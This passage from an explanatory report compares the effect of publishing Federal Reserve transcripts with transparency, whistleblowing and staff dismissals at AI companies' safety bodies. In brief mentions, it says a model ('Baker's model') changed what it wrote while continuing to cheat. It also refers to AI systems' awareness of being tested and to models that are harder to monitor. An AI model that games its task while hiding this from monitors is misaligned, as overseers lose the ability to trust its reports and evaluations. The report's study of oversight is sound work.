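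They studied the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, covering roughly four years before and after. They used software to identify the topics each member discussed, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members gave prepared views on the economy. In the second, they debated interest rates, with Greenspan speaking first. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last two columns compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve system.

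| Per member, per meeting | Economy, all members | Interest rates, all members | Economy, extra change for newcomers | Interest rates, extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10%, on weak evidence | Up 30% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% | No clear change | Down 52% |
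| Numbers quoted | Up 53% | Up 45% | Up 48% | Up 78% |

Members made longer speeches with more figures in them, and the debate on interest rates became less of a conversation. Newcomers changed the most. The range of topics they raised in the prepared discussion widened relative to that of experienced colleagues, which suggests they had done more homework. After Greenspan made his proposal, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to disagree with him.

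Hansen and colleagues call the better preparation "discipline" and the reluctance to stand out "conformity". They also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up a speaker's topics. After 1993, other members, and Greenspan in particular, took up newcomers' topics more often. Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

Some of these results are less secure than others. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, though editing would not easily explain why newcomers changed more than their colleagues. The finding on dissent depends on how researchers measure it. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members discussed and found no clear change for the committee as a whole. With Meade and Stasavage's original measure, the difference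 between newcomers and experienced members was not statistically significant either. They also repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990. As they had hoped, most of the effects did not appear, but newcomers' extra use of numbers when discussing the economy was about as large as with the actual date, though not statistically significant. Some of the apparent discipline may therefore have begun before anyone knew about the transcripts.

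#### Whether the decisions improved

A committee could sound more timid and still make better decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure this using data from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model of how members form a view, how much they care about their reputations and how often they recommend the right policy. They estimated that publicity made members' recommendations more accurate in recessions, less accurate in booms and more accurate overall.

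Their explanation is that members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates. Scrutiny of the record seems to have changed the members' advice as well as their wording, which would support Peters's argument that people try to live up to the reasons they give. Baker's model, however, changed what it wrote and went on cheating. The result about interest rates also depends on the model used to infer the right rate, since nobody can observe that rate directly.

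Members can also avoid a record by talking outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, recalled that the chairman used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. If members had settled their arguments in these conversations, the transcripts would show less disagreement even if members had disagreed just as much as before. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because the effects were stronger among the regional bank presidents, most of whom work far from the chairman's office.

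### How far a safety committee resembles a central bank

Like the FOMC, a company's safety committee is a group of experts who must agree on a decision with incomplete evidence, and a powerful person may already have a preference. According to *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. OpenAI's chief executive has even greater formal power than the Fed chair, because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

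FOMC members also tend to disagree about how monetary policy affects the economy, not just about the facts. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, showed this using old transcripts, even though the committee's public statements usually sounded unanimous. Members of a safety committee could likewise accept the same test results but disagree about how much an AI system's awareness of being tested undermines those results. A system card that gives only the agreed conclusion would hide that disagreement.

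The largest difference is job security. A full term for a Federal Reserve governor is 14 years, and the regional banks appoint their own presidents. A company's safety staff usually work for the people whose plans they criticise, and many own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Lawyers could also use frank minutes against the company in court. Company staff would therefore probably conform more than Federal Reserve officials do, and they could easily move a difficult conversation to a chat channel or a corridor.

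It would also be harder to find out whether publicity had improved a company's decisions. The FOMC has made the same kind of decision about eight times a year for decades. A company makes far fewer decisions about models that might be dangerous, and a reckless release may do no visible harm. The Federal Reserve's experience is good evidence that publicity changes how experts talk, but much weaker evidence that it would make AI releases safer.

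### When insiders contradict the official account

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about the board in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, says Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

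Murati could face prosecution for lying under oath, which makes her account stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. But she was recalling a conversation from a job she had left, and she now runs another AI company. Her statement is about what Altman told her, and doesn't by itself prove that the model was released without a review. The lawyers' written advice and a dated approval from the board would settle most of the remaining questions. If nobody made such records at the time, the public can only compare people's memories.

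The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both could be partly right if the team kept its name but much of its work moved elsewhere. A published list of who was responsible for which safety risks before and after the change would make this easy to resolve.

The most recent accounts concern models that the public has never used. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, or thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks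 were.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply indicated how many employees disagreed with the leadership or what they objected to.

Two dozen sources show that the doubts are real, but not how common they are among thousands of employees. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Companies could provide better evidence by surveying all the staff who work on a model, before releasing it, and publishing the full range of answers. They would have to word the questions more neutrally than Anthropic did in its survey of 16 employees, and someone outside the company should collect the replies.

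### How staff can report a concern

An employee who thinks an official record is wrong can tell a manager, use a formal reporting channel, go to the authorities or speak publicly. Anthropic lists three internal channels in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

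Critics asked early on how the anonymous channel worked. Commenters on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* suggested that Anthropic publish the channel's rules or let an outside auditor read them and give an opinion. One asked whether employees could also report concerns to a government. Anthropic published the rules in December 2025.

In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, welcomed Anthropic's decision to do so but described the document's limits. The published policy covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct and violations of law. Staff could report anonymously through software from an outside supplier. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to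 the company's president if they concerned that officer's behaviour.

This arrangement is awkward for disputes about a release, because an employee who thinks a risk assessment is wrong may be complaining to the officer who approved it. Anthropic says a later update, posted in March 2026, added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could help someone who is unsure of the rules and reluctant to accuse a colleague.

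AIWI also cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs a large whistleblower programme. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the insiders had first reported the problem within their company. In 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the person had also reported internally first. The 95% figure does not measure how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation. Most people report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would probably come from that group even if it faced no greater risk. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route and suffered no retaliation.

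#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A published policy may not reassure employees who see colleagues lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors of the position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak had also investigated why the Astra models were harder to monitor and had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

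In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the company to write clear rules and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of employees.

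OpenAI disagreed about how clear the rules had been, saying in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Dated copies of the policies would help to settle whether the researchers could have known they were breaking them. An independent reviewer could also read the investigation in confidence, which would protect the employees' privacy better than publishing it.

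Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have discouraged other employees from speaking. If staff don't know which conversations with METR are allowed, the cautious choice is to say less. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the case exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he sees more cases where internal channels fail than where they work. Nobody has published evidence on how the dismissals affected how many concerns OpenAI's staff raise.

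Some employees prefer to resign before they speak. They no longer have to fear dismissal, but they also can't see what the company does next. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

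### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Delayed publication** has been tested more thoroughly than the other remedies, and it solves only part of the problem. Members of the Federal Reserve's FOMC knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, but they still became less spontaneous. Their experience does not show whether a longer delay would have restored their candour, or whether a summary without names would have affected them less. Five years would be far too long for AI, since a company may replace a model within months. Nobody has tested a delay of a year or so for a safety committee's discussions.

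A record of the FOMC's votes would have missed most of the disagreement that members voiced in discussion. In the studies, newcomers contributed more in the part of the meeting they had prepared for and became more cautious after the chairman had spoken. A safety committee might therefore do better to ask each member for a written judgement, with reasons, before the chief executive or anyone else senior gives a view. It could then publish the number of objections and a summary of them without saying who made each one. The written judgements would also provide a dated record of what members thought before they knew how the release had gone.

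The most direct evidence from AI companies supports confidential review. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct what it had said about training pressure on Claude's reasoning, and exposed the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. But these are only a few cases, and most involve one reviewer and one company. A confidential reader also puts some pressure on staff, who may write more carefully for METR than for one another. Reviewers can reduce this effect by reading messages staff wrote before they knew about the review and by interviewing them without their managers present.

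Companies should not consider how frank an employee's internal documents are when deciding pay and promotion, just as developers should not use a monitor's alarms to train a model. An employee who writes down a serious doubt that turns out to be mistaken should not suffer for it.

Protected reporting is necessary when the people who write the record are concealing something, but there is little evidence on how well it works in AI companies. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The law can discourage open retaliation, but employees may still worry about being passed over for promotion or losing access to a project. AIWI wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation and whether they were satisfied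 with the process. When AIWI wrote, no leading AI company regularly published such figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a channel receives few reports because there is little to report or because staff don't trust it.
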